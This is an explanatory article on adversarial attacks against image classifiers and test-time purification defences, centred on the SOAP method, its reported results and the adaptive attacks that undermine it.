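# Test-time purification of adversarial inputs with an auxiliary task, and the limits of task-dependent defences

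## What is adversarial purification, and what can “task” mean in it?

Adversarial purification defends machine-learning models against inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. A procedure called a purifier changes an input just before the model processes it, and the change is meant to undo whatever an attacker did. The defender usually cannot tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones, so the purifier is typically applied to all of them. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, but *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies purification to software that detects faked speech.

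Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why slight changes can have large effects. A linear unit multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifting each by about 3% of the brightness range moves the sum by about 96 times the average weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and an attack based on that argument fooled a wide variety of models.

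### Attacks, and how to count their successes

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) limits the change to each pixel value separately. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) limits the overall length of the change, so an attacker can concentrate most of it in a few pixels.

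Within the budget the attacker tries to raise the model's loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single move:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient after each:

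xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget or the valid colour range. (The attacker climbs the loss; the “descent” in the name refers to the negative of the loss.)

Suppose two pixels have values 100 and 200, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the gradient is +0.30 for the first value and −0.02 for the second. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so one step gives 102 and 198. The second value's gradient may be positive at this new point, in which case the next step gives 104 and 200. If the first value's gradient stays positive, that value reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. FGSM would move directly from the original values to 108 and 192, even if the second value's gradient changed sign after a step of only 2.

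PGD became the standard test partly because of an experiment by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much higher losses. But the networks had no purifier in front of them, and a purifier can make the gradients much harder to compute.

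Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If PGD succeeds on 60 images out of 100, the robust accuracy under PGD is 40%. The other 40 images may be safe, or PGD may have missed a change that would have fooled the model. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats every measured robust accuracy as an upper bound on the true one, which is the accuracy under the best possible attack.

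The figure also depends on the threat model, which is what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights. Croce and colleagues' white-box attacker also knows that a purifier is in use and has its parameters, and lacks only the state of the random number generator. A black-box attacker has none of this and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks. Black-box attackers can still do damage, because adversarial examples computed on one model often work on another. Using them this way is called a transfer attack. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) tests a version in which the attacker starts with 150 images, generates more, asks the target model to label them, trains a substitute model on the result and attacks the substitute.

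### Training on attacks, or cleaning the input

The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which puts attacked inputs into the training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker searches for the worst change δ within the budget. In the outer problem, the developer searches for weights that keep the average loss low despite that change. In practice, the developer replaces each batch of training images with PGD-attacked versions and then updates the weights as usual. Under PGD, Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 46% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Undefended networks score close to zero.

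Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so each update takes about eleven times the work. *NADD* (2026) notes the difficulty this causes on large collections such as ImageNet. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on untouched images. In *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) trained a mid-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD attacks. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42% but lowered its accuracy on untouched images from 91% to 74%. Under a different attack, bounded in ℓ2, the adversarially trained network scored 3%. That test was harsh, since its ℓ2 budget was 2 and Croce and colleagues used 0.5 in one of their own tests, but the result fits a common complaint that the protection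 often extends little beyond the attacks used in training.

Purification instead changes the input, and in many designs it can leave the model as it is. It began with Gu and Rigazio (2014), who cleaned attacked digits in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* using denoising autoencoders (networks that learn to turn corrupted inputs back into clean ones). Two later methods use models of clean images. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) searches for a more probable image close to the input, and Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a generator can produce.

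Gu and Rigazio also found a weakness that has persisted in adversarial purification. Their autoencoder removed at least 90% of the errors that existing adversarial examples caused. But an autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the combined networks this way, the average distortion needed for a successful attack was 41% to 60% smaller than for the classifiers alone, so adding the autoencoder had made the system easier to attack.

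It therefore matters what an author means by "white-box". Song and colleagues used the word for an attacker with access to the classifier's weights but not to the purifier. With an ordinarily trained classifier, PixelDefend had a reported robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack on the classifier and purifier together that reduced this accuracy to 9%.

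A purifier does not recover the original image. Shi and colleagues point out that this problem has no unique solution, since the same attacked image could have come from several clean ones. They instead look for an image that the model classifies correctly and that stays within a purification budget, the largest change the purifier may make. Song and colleagues note that this budget is hard to choose, because a small one may leave the attack in place and a large one may change what the picture shows. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the purifiers it examined mostly smoothed or redirected the attacker's change and seldom restored the model's original response.

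### Supervision without labels

A purifier needs some quantity to improve. It can't use the classification loss, because computing that requires the true class, which is unknown when the model is in use. Self-supervised learning provides a substitute by training a network on a task whose correct answers come from the data itself, without human labelling. Three such tasks matter for purification.

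In reconstruction, an encoder compresses the image into a short internal description and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. The loss is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. Developers often add noise to the encoder's input to prevent the network from just copying its input.

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the rotation. The correct answer is known from how the image was rotated, so nobody has to label the images. The network has to find the objects in a photograph and learn which way up they normally appear, and much of this also helps it recognise them. On CIFAR-10, they trained the first two blocks of a network on rotations alone and only the last block on class labels, and it reached 91.2% accuracy. The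 same network reached 92.8% when trained on class labels throughout, and 72.5% when its early blocks were random and untrained.

The remaining task, which Shi and colleagues call label consistency, is agreement between augmented copies of an image. The developer makes two versions of the image by cropping, flipping or adding noise, passes both through the classifier and uses the squared distance between their class scores as the loss. An image should get similar scores after a flip, whatever its correct label is.

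None of these tasks suits every kind of data. Rotation is unsuitable for handwritten digits, because a 0 or an 8 looks the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9. Flipped digits also make little sense, which rules out the usual augmented copies. Reconstruction works well on digits, but Shi and colleagues report that it is hard to do with an autoencoder on more realistic images.

### Two tasks and several kinds of dependence

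The word “task” has two meanings in this literature. The auxiliary task, such as rotation prediction, guides the purifier, which can lower the task's loss without knowing the true class. The downstream task is what the protected model does, such as classification or segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). Calling a purifier “task-agnostic” could mean that it needs no particular auxiliary task, or that it works unchanged for different downstream tasks. A method can have either property without the other.

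Purifiers also differ in how closely they depend on the model they protect. Croce and colleagues distinguish extra networks trained jointly with the model, extra networks bound to it in some other way, and stand-alone ones. The dependence is closest in joint training, where one network learns both the downstream and the auxiliary task, as in SOAP, the method of Shi and colleagues. An add-on purifier leaves a trained model's weights fixed but may still use its internal features. *AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) attaches a small network to two layers of a frozen classifier and trains it to distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are more independent, because their purifiers are trained on data alone and never use the classifier. A further goal is a single purifier that works for several downstream tasks.

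These steps look like a ladder from dependence to freedom, but the training procedures show something less orderly.

| Purifier | Requires training the model for it | Uses the model's features to purify | Trains on attacks against the model | Trains on the model's own training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP (Shi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AID-Purifier (Hwang and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
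| PixelDefend (Song and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |

AID-Purifier removes the need for joint training, but its training requires class labels, which SOAP's auxiliary losses do not. Hwang and colleagues train it by running PGD against the particular classifier, and PGD needs the labels. SOAP's auxiliary task is still tied to classification in the label-consistency version, because the scores come from the classifier itself.

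The last column is the same for all four. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are independent of the classifier's architecture, but their developers trained them on the same images as the classifier, and the quality of such a purifier is limited by how well it models those images. Shi and colleagues left Defense-GAN out of their CIFAR-10 comparison because it did not work on that dataset. PixelDefend's purification budget also depends on the attack and the classifier, since Song and colleagues set it somewhat above the attacker's expected budget but low enough to preserve accuracy on clean images.

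Independence from the downstream task is a separate property. Song and colleagues justify their small changes to an image on the ground that its true label stays the same. That standard is reasonable for a classifier, but a segmentation model also needs the outlines of objects. A purifier could blur the outline of a dog without making the dog any less recognisable.

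## How can a self-supervised task clean an attacked image?

Shi and colleagues presented Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification (SOAP) at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. To their knowledge, it was the first method to purify inputs at test time with a self-supervised task. During training, a single network learns both to classify images and to do a self-supervised task, such as predicting how an image has been rotated. At test time, a purifier adjusts the pixels of each image so that the network does better at the self-supervised task. The network then classifies the adjusted image.

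A small change to an image's pixels grows as it passes through a network's layers, until the network's internal description of the image resembles that of a wrong class. If the self-supervised task relies on the same internal description, the attack should also hurt performance on that task, which the defender can measure without knowing the true class. Shi and colleagues assume that a large auxiliary loss "often implies" a large classification loss. They found that attacked images had a higher average auxiliary loss than clean ones, and that purification brought the average back down to about the clean level. These findings don't establish that classification also improves, and many individual images may not follow the average.

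### One encoder, two heads

The network has an encoder f, which turns an image x into a representation z = f(x), a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns z into class scores. SOAP adds an auxiliary head h, which also takes z as input and does the self-supervised task. In the rotation version, g and h are each a single linear layer, so the shared encoder does nearly all the computation.

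If the defender knew the true class y and the attacker's budget ε_adv, purification would be an ordinary optimisation problem:

min over x_pfy of L_cls(g(f(x_pfy)), y), subject to ‖x_pfy − x_adv‖ ≤ ε_adv

x_adv is the attacked image, x_pfy is the purified image and L_cls is the classification loss. The defender doesn't know the true label y or the attack budget ε_adv, so SOAP replaces L_cls with the auxiliary loss L_aux and ε_adv with a purification budget ε_pfy.

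Joint training is supposed to make L_aux a good substitute. The developer chooses the weights of f, g and h together to minimise the following sum, averaged over the training images:

L_cls(g(f(x)), y) + α · L_aux(h(f(x)))

The weight α sets how much the auxiliary task counts. Shi and colleagues used 100 for reconstruction, 0.5 for rotation and 1 for label consistency, but these values are hard to compare because the losses have different scales. Each update changes the encoder using the gradients of both losses, so the encoder has to produce a representation that serves both tasks.

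SOAP trains on ordinary images with random noise added, which avoids the computation that adversarial training needs to generate attacks. Each update processes four copies of each image for the rotation task and two for label consistency, whereas the seven-step PGD training that Shi and colleagues used for comparison needs eight gradient computations. In their timings on one graphics processor, SOAP trained much faster than PGD adversarial training. It took about as long as single-step adversarial training on small networks and somewhat longer on large ones.

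### PGD run downhill

When the model is in use, its weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The purifier looks for a change δ that solves

min over δ of L_aux(h(f(x_adv + δ))), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_pfy

with every value of x_adv + δ inside the valid colour range. It uses the same procedure as a PGD attack, except that it follows the auxiliary loss and goes down instead of up. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats this step:

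δ ← δ − γ · sign(∇ₓ L_aux(h(f(x_adv + δ))))

After each step, the purifier clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε_pfy to +ε_pfy, then clips the image to the valid colour range. After T steps, the classifier processes x_adv + δ. One equation in the original paper has a plus sign before γ, which would raise the auxiliary loss, but the paper's pseudocode has the correct minus sign. With T = 1 and γ = ε_pfy, the purifier takes an FGSM step with the sign reversed, to lower the auxiliary loss.

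On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues used five steps of 4/255. Suppose an attacker has raised a pixel value from 100 to 108, and the purification budget is 12. If the auxiliary loss rises with this value, the gradient is positive and the first step lowers the value to 104. If the gradient stays positive, the second step restores it to 100 and the third lowers it to 96, the minimum the budget allows. If the gradient were negative at the start, the first step would instead raise the value to 112, further from the original. The purifier has no record of the original value, so it cannot check whether a step corrects the value or adds to the error. Purification succeeds if all the changes together lead the classifier to the right class.

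Five steps of 4/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, whatever the budget. This is well above the attacker's 8/255. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attacker's budget was 0.3 and the purifier took five steps of 0.1.

These steps are large for finding a minimum. Shi and colleagues report that a few large steps worked better than many small ones, because small steps could leave the purifier stuck in a local minimum close to the attacked image. Large steps leave some noise behind, but Shi and colleagues say the classifier can cope with it because it was trained on noisy images.

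### Three losses and the data they suit

In principle any self-supervised loss could guide the purifier. Shi and colleagues list three requirements for a suitable one:

- The loss has to respond to the shift in the representation that an attack causes. If an attack leaves the loss unchanged, lowering the loss will not undo the attack.
- It has to be differentiable with respect to every pixel. A pixel that has no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero and stays as the attacker left it.
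- It has to be cheap to compute, both in training and afterwards, because the purifier computes it many times for each image.

They tested three losses. For reconstruction, h is a decoder and the loss is

L_aux = ‖x − h(f(x + η))‖²

where η is random noise during training and zero during purification. The classifier never receives the decoder's output. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder passed its cleaned image on to the classifier, but SOAP uses the reconstruction error only to find out which way to move each pixel. The image x appears twice in the formula, so a pixel can lower the loss either by moving closer to its reconstructed value or by changing the representation from which the decoder works. Shi and colleagues printed some of the decoder's outputs to illustrate the effect. In one case the attacked network took an 8 for a 3, and after purification it classified the digit as an 8 again.

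They did not use reconstruction on CIFAR-10 because autoencoders have trouble with realistic photographs. A purifier has to detect the extra error that an attack adds, and this small error is presumably hard to separate from the rest if the decoder already rebuilds clean photographs badly.

For rotation prediction, h estimates the probability of each of the four rotations and the loss is

L_aux = −Σ_ω log h(f(x_ω))_ω

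Here x_ω is the image rotated by ω degrees, and h(f(x_ω))_ω is the probability the head gives to the correct rotation. The sum runs over 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. All four copies come from the same pixels, so each pixel's gradient combines evidence from four views. Shi and colleagues used this loss in training but found it made the purification budgets too small, so for purification they replaced it with the squared difference between the four probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true rotation and 0 for the others).

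Gidaris and colleagues chose rotations by right angles because these only rearrange the pixels. Resizing an image leaves faint traces, which a network could learn to detect without recognising anything in the picture. They also point out that the task is well defined only because people usually photograph objects the right way up, and they make an exception for pictures that show only round objects. Digits such as 0 and 8 also look much the same upside down, so the head can only guess between two of the rotations, with or without an attack, and its loss is a poor sign of an attack. Choosing a suitable dataset does not entirely remove this problem, because even mostly upright photographs can include a picture of a ball.

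Label consistency needs no separate head. The classifier itself plays the part of h, and the loss is

L_aux = ‖g(f(a₁(x))) − g(f(a₂(x)))‖²

where a₁ and a₂ are the two alterations, which are random during training. For purification, Shi and colleagues made a₁ the unaltered image and a₂ a fixed flip and crop. Cropping discards some pixels, so the unaltered copy is there to ensure that every pixel affects the loss. The flip makes the two copies different enough for their scores to disagree.

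Suppose an attacked picture of a cat scores 1 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", while its flipped copy scores 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". The loss is (1 − 3)² + (4 − 2)² = 8. It falls to zero whenever both copies get the same scores, whether those are 3 and 2, which classify the picture as a cat, or 1 and 4, which classify it as a dog. Whether the purifier reaches the correct label depends on how the trained network responds to changes in the pixels.

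Shi and colleagues experimented only on images, but they expected the approach to work on any type of data with a suitable self-supervised task. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2025) applied self-supervised purification to graphs, which are networks of nodes and links, to defend against attacks that alter a graph's structure. Their purifier is independent of the classifier, so their work doesn't test SOAP's joint training.

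### Choosing a purification budget for each image

The defender does not know the attacker's budget, so Shi and colleagues also used the auxiliary loss to choose the purification budget. They purified the same image with a range of budgets and kept the version with the lowest auxiliary loss. If several budgets tied for the lowest loss, they chose the smallest.

Shi and colleagues based this rule on the average auxiliary loss of attacked images, which fell as the purification budget grew and levelled off once the budget slightly exceeded the attacker's. They could therefore estimate the size of the attack from the point where the loss levelled off. This estimate was slightly too high, but they found that a budget somewhat larger than the attacker's improved accuracy.

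Choosing the budget with the lowest loss is less principled than it may look. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect optimiser's loss would never rise as the budget grew. The lowest loss would then identify the attacker's budget only if the loss stopped falling completely at that budget. SOAP's purifier takes five coarse steps and is far from a perfect optimiser, so its loss can also rise as the budget grows. The budget with the lowest loss therefore depends partly on where those five steps end.

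SOAP saves computation in training, but trying so many budgets makes it slow each time the model is used. Croce and colleagues counted eleven budgets in the label-consistency version, with five steps for each and two copies of the image at each step. That makes 110 forward and backward passes through the network, plus one forward pass to classify the result. In their measurements, SOAP took 518 times as long as the same network without purification. Shi and colleagues call the extra computation "practically negligible per sample". A network that needs a millisecond per image would take about half a second with SOAP, which is tolerable for a single photograph but a serious burden for a service that classifies millions of them.

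The original paper also reports results for an "oracle" budget, chosen separately for each image to give the correct class if any budget does. This method can't be deployed because choosing the budget requires knowing the true class. On untouched CIFAR-10 images, the oracle reached 94.06% accuracy, compared with 90.54% for a network with no defence, only because it had several attempts at each image.

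The oracle still helps show where purification goes wrong. With label consistency, accuracy under PGD was 51.42% with the automatically chosen budgets and 62.29% with the oracle's, so a better selection rule could have gained up to about 11 percentage points. With rotation prediction, the figures were 38.53% and 39.40%. For nearly all the images that rotation failed to repair, no budget in the range would have helped, so the auxiliary gradient pointed in unhelpful directions. The oracle's accuracy, which Shi and colleagues describe as an upper bound on SOAP's performance, is a bound only for the attack they used, since a stronger attack could lower it too.

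### The accuracy first reported

The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used a budget of 8/255 for both FGSM and PGD, and PGD took 20 steps of 2/255. Shi and colleagues also ran two attacks bounded in ℓ2, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which search for the smallest change that produces an error. The table gives accuracies in percent for the smaller of their two networks. They call it ResNet-18, but its layers have only 16 to 64 feature maps, compared with 64 to 512 in the usual ResNet-18.

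| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54 | 15.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.26 |
| PGD adversarial training | 74.23 | 47.43 | 42.11 | 3.14 | 25.84 |
| PixelDefend | 79.00 | 39.85 | 29.89 | 76.47 | 76.89 |
| SOAP with rotation, purifier off | 73.64 | 5.77 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 13.65 |
| SOAP with rotation, purifier on | 71.97 | 35.80 | 38.53 | 68.22 | 68.44 |
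| SOAP with label consistency, purifier off | 86.36 | 22.81 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 8.52 |
| SOAP with label consistency, purifier on | 84.07 | 51.02 | 51.42 | 73.95 | 74.79 |

With label consistency, SOAP beat adversarial training by 9 points under PGD and by 10 points on untouched images. With the purifier off, the same network scored 0.15% under PGD, so joint training alone gave practically no protection. On the larger Wide-ResNet-28, SOAP scored 53.58% under PGD, compared with 41.50% for adversarial training.

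Shi and colleagues list these as white-box attacks, but they computed each one on the classifier without its purifier and then applied the purifier to the result. Croce and colleagues repeated the FGSM test with the published code and model and got 54.5% on 1,000 test images, so the original figures are reproducible with the original attack.

Scores under Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool may be high because these attacks stop soon after an image crosses into a wrong class, so a small push in roughly the right direction could bring it back. One result on the larger network fits this explanation. With label consistency, that network was already fairly resistant to DeepFool before purification, so the attack had to make larger changes. Shi and colleagues attribute the low accuracy after purification (60.56%, compared with 80.33% under Carlini–Wagner) to these larger changes. On the smaller network,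 PixelDefend did slightly better than SOAP under both attacks.

On handwritten digits, SOAP used reconstruction, and the results were more mixed. Under PGD, a small fully connected network reached 61.88% accuracy with SOAP, 57.07% with adversarial training and 84.10% with Defense-GAN. A convolutional network reached 84.92%, 93.22% and 91.93% respectively. SOAP kept accuracy on untouched digits close to that of the undefended networks, whereas adversarial training cut the fully connected network's accuracy on them from 98% to 77%.

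The results on digits also show that joint training can make a network more robust even without purification. With the purifier off, the jointly trained convolutional network scored 65.35% under FGSM, while the undefended one scored 1.49%. Joint training also helped in a black-box test like the one for Defense-GAN, in which the attacker computed FGSM attacks on a substitute model. When the target and the substitute were both fully connected, accuracy was 25.45% without a defence, 78.52% with joint training and 90.35% with purification added, so joint training alone provided about four-fifths of the improvement.

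The auxiliary task may contribute little to that part of the gain. SOAP was trained on digits with heavy random noise, with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, and training on noise can by itself make a network less sensitive to small changes. Shi and colleagues' tables include no network trained on noisy digits without the auxiliary task, so they don't show how much the noise and the task each contributed.

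### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Since the purifier changes every image, its effect on unattacked images matters. SOAP can lower accuracy on them both by making the network learn an additional task from noisy images and by altering the images themselves. The next table separates these effects, showing accuracy in percent on unattacked images. It includes CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

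| Dataset and network | No defence | PGD adversarial training | Rotation: purifier off → on | Label consistency: purifier off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.54 | 74.23 | 73.64 → 71.97 | 86.36 → 84.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28 | 95.13 | 85.92 | 88.68 → 90.94 | 93.40 → 91.89 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.56 | 42.15 | 40.47 → 35.21 | 57.86 → 52.91 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28 | 78.16 | 62.71 | 60.33 → 60.80 | 74.04 → 61.01 |

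Before any purification was applied, training on rotations lowered the small network's accuracy by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100. An earlier experiment by Gidaris and colleagues suggests why. They trained a five-block network on rotations alone, then tested how well a classifier could recognise objects from each block's features. Accuracy was 89.76% with features from the second block but only 50.37% with those from the fifth, probably because the last blocks had specialised in rotation. SOAP attaches both heads to the end of the encoder, so the final features have to serve both tasks, and a small network has less capacity for that. The larger network's accuracy fell by only 6 points on CIFAR-10. Noise in the training images may also explain part of the drop.

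The purifier itself usually lowered accuracy on untouched images by a few more points. With the larger network, however, it slightly improved accuracy when the auxiliary task was rotation prediction, and lowered it by another 13 points when the task was label consistency on CIFAR-100. In that last case, SOAP was less accurate than PGD adversarial training on untouched images (61.01% against 62.71%) but clearly more accurate under PGD attack (37.53% against 21.34%).

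On CIFAR-100, the larger network with label consistency loses about 17 points of accuracy on untouched images and gains about 37 on attacked ones. If every error is equally bad, SOAP therefore makes fewer errors than the undefended network only when more than about 31% of the inputs are attacks. For the small network on CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 11%. Most systems receive far fewer attacks than that, so for them SOAP is worthwhile only if the errors an attacker causes are much worse than ordinary ones, which is plausible for a security system but harder to argue for a photo album.

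### An attacker who takes the auxiliary task into account

Since SOAP looks for images with a low auxiliary loss, an obvious response is to attack with images whose auxiliary loss is already low. The purifier would then have little to correct. Shi and colleagues tested this with what they call an auxiliary-aware attack, which runs PGD on the combined objective

L_cls(g(f(x)), y) − β · L_aux(h(f(x)))

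A positive β rewards the attacker for keeping the auxiliary loss low. With β = 0 the attack is ordinary PGD, and with a negative β the attacker tries to disrupt both tasks.

Shi and colleagues varied β and measured accuracy before and after purification. Negative values weakened the attack, and accuracy after purification rose for all three auxiliary tasks as β became more negative. With positive values, accuracy after purification also rose for reconstruction and label consistency, but stayed about the same for rotation prediction. They concluded that the attacker gains nothing from knowing about the defence, at least not “in a straightforward way”. Their abstract omits this qualification and describes the method as robust even against adversaries who know the purification strategy.

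They attribute the rising accuracy to the auxiliary term interfering with the gradient of the classification loss. Suppose the classification loss has a gradient of +0.30 at some pixel and the auxiliary loss has a gradient of +0.10. With β = 1 the combined gradient is +0.20, and the pixel moves up just as in ordinary PGD. With β = 4 the combined gradient is −0.10, so the pixel moves down and the classification loss falls. If this happens to many pixels, the attack no longer causes many errors in the first place.

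This explanation counts against the conclusion, because it implies that the modified attack was poor, and resisting a poor attack is weak evidence that a defence is strong. An attacker who knows about the auxiliary task can also set β to zero, and so can always do at least as well as one who doesn't.

The objective also has a more basic gap, because it scores the image before purification, whereas the attacker cares about the class the network assigns afterwards. Writing π for the purifier, a complete attack would maximise L_cls(g(f(π(x))), y), which requires estimating how a change in the original pixels carries through all the purification steps. Shi and colleagues did not try this. Croce and colleagues later attacked the complete system using an approximate gradient and reduced the accuracy of the small label-consistency model to 3.7%.

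## When does a lower auxiliary loss mean a better classification?

SOAP assumes that whatever hurts classification also hurts the auxiliary task, and that repairing the auxiliary task repairs the classification. Shi and colleagues say that a large auxiliary loss "often" means a large classification loss. Even if it always did, some misclassified images could still have a small auxiliary loss, and the purifier would leave those almost unchanged. A secure defence needs the converse, that every successful attack raises the auxiliary loss. The purifier also has to move the image towards the correct class, which lowering the auxiliary loss does not guarantee.

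The evidence for these assumptions comes mostly from attacks that ignored the auxiliary task. SOAP's average auxiliary loss rose under PGD. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) reports the same for a contrastive loss, which is low when a network gives similar descriptions to altered copies of one image and different descriptions to other images. The paper's evidence that purification reverses the damage is weaker, because among images that the purifier returned to the right class, the network's internal description was only about 10% closer to the original on average.

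An attacker who knows about the defence will look for exceptions to this pattern, and needs only one within the perturbation budget. A strong correlation across ordinary attacks doesn't rule out such an exception.

### A linear illustration

A made-up linear example, far simpler than real networks, shows how a perfect correlation can fail to protect a classifier. The classifier gives an image x the score w·x and is correct as long as the score is positive. The auxiliary loss is ½(v·x)². The unit vectors w and v meet at an angle θ. Every clean image has v·x = 0, so its auxiliary loss is zero. The attacker may move the image by up to ε in Euclidean norm.

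Suppose that images have two values, that v = (0, 1), and that θ is 60°, so that w is about (0.87, 0.5). Clean images lie on the horizontal axis. An ordinary attacker shifts the image directly against w, by (−0.87ε, −0.5ε), which lowers the score by ε. The purifier follows the gradient of the auxiliary loss, which is vertical, until the loss is zero. This removes the vertical part of the attack and leaves the horizontal part, −0.87ε, which still lowers the score by 0.87 × 0.87ε, or about 0.75ε. For any angle θ, the attack still lowers the score by ε·sin²θ after full purification.

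An attacker who knows the defence can do better by moving only horizontally, at right angles to v. This lowers the score by ε·sinθ, or 0.87ε, and leaves the auxiliary loss at zero, so the purifier leaves the input unchanged.

| Angle between w and v | Ordinary attack, no purifier | Ordinary attack, purified | Attack at right angles to v, purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | ε | 0.25ε | 0.50ε |
| 60° | ε | 0.75ε | 0.87ε |
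| 90° | ε | ε | ε |

If a clean image has a score of 0.8ε and an angle of 60°, the ordinary attack makes the score negative when there is no purifier. With a purifier, the score ends at 0.05ε after the same attack, and a researcher would count the image as robust, but the attack at right angles lowers the score to −0.07ε.

Ordinary attacks of different sizes would not have exposed this weakness. An attack of length t against w lowers the score by t and raises the auxiliary loss to ½t²cos²θ, so at any angle below 90° a larger drop in the score always comes with a higher auxiliary loss. Lowering the auxiliary loss can even reduce the score further. Moving the image by (−0.8ε, +0.6ε) lowers the score by about 0.39ε. The purifier then removes the vertical part, which had been raising the score, and the total drop becomes 0.69ε.

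The purified classifier is also equivalent to a simpler one. Full purification turns x into x − (v·x)v, and the score of that image is

w·x − (v·x)(w·v) = (w − cosθ·v)·x

This is the score of a static linear classifier with v projected out of its weights. Clean images have v·x = 0, so both classifiers give them the same scores, and the original classifier's weight on v only gave an attacker another direction to use. Training could have removed that weight and achieved the same result without test-time optimisation.

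A small angle does not make the purified classifier more secure either, despite the figures in the table. The damage shrinks with the angle, but so does the score of a clean image, which is a·sinθ for an image at a distance a along the horizontal axis. An attacker who moves at right angles to v must therefore cover the distance a to change the class, whatever the angle.

The proof of this equivalence covers only the linear case, with purification run to completion. In a deep network, the auxiliary gradient points in different directions for different images, and a purifier such as SOAP's takes only a few coarse steps, so no single projection of the weights would reproduce the purifier's effect.

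### When the two gradients agree

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, proved that lowering a self-supervised loss must help classification under a certain condition. Their network, like SOAP's, learns classification and rotation prediction together, and the two tasks share its early layers. SOAP changes the image, whereas test-time training adjusts the weights of the shared layers to predict the image's rotation better, then classifies the image with the adjusted network.

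Let g_cls and g_aux be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights. The theorem assumes that neither gradient is longer than G, and that the classification loss is convex and β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit the weights move. If the inner product g_cls·g_aux exceeds a positive number c, one step of size c/(βG²) down the auxiliary loss is guaranteed to lower the classification loss on that image.

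The reason is a standard inequality for a step of size η:

new classification loss ≤ old classification loss − η·(g_cls·g_aux) + ½·β·η²·‖g_aux‖²

The middle term is the gain from moving in a direction that suits both tasks. The last term accounts for the gradient changing during the step. It grows with the square of the step size, so a small enough step always leaves a net gain. With the step size in the theorem, the loss falls by at least c²/(2βG²). Sun and colleagues also use convexity in their proof, but the inequality holds without it, which matters because the losses of deep networks are not convex.

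For a small linear network that predicts numbers, the condition requires that the errors on the two tasks have the same sign and that the two heads use the shared features in similar ways. Joint training on clean data does not ensure that either will hold for a new image.

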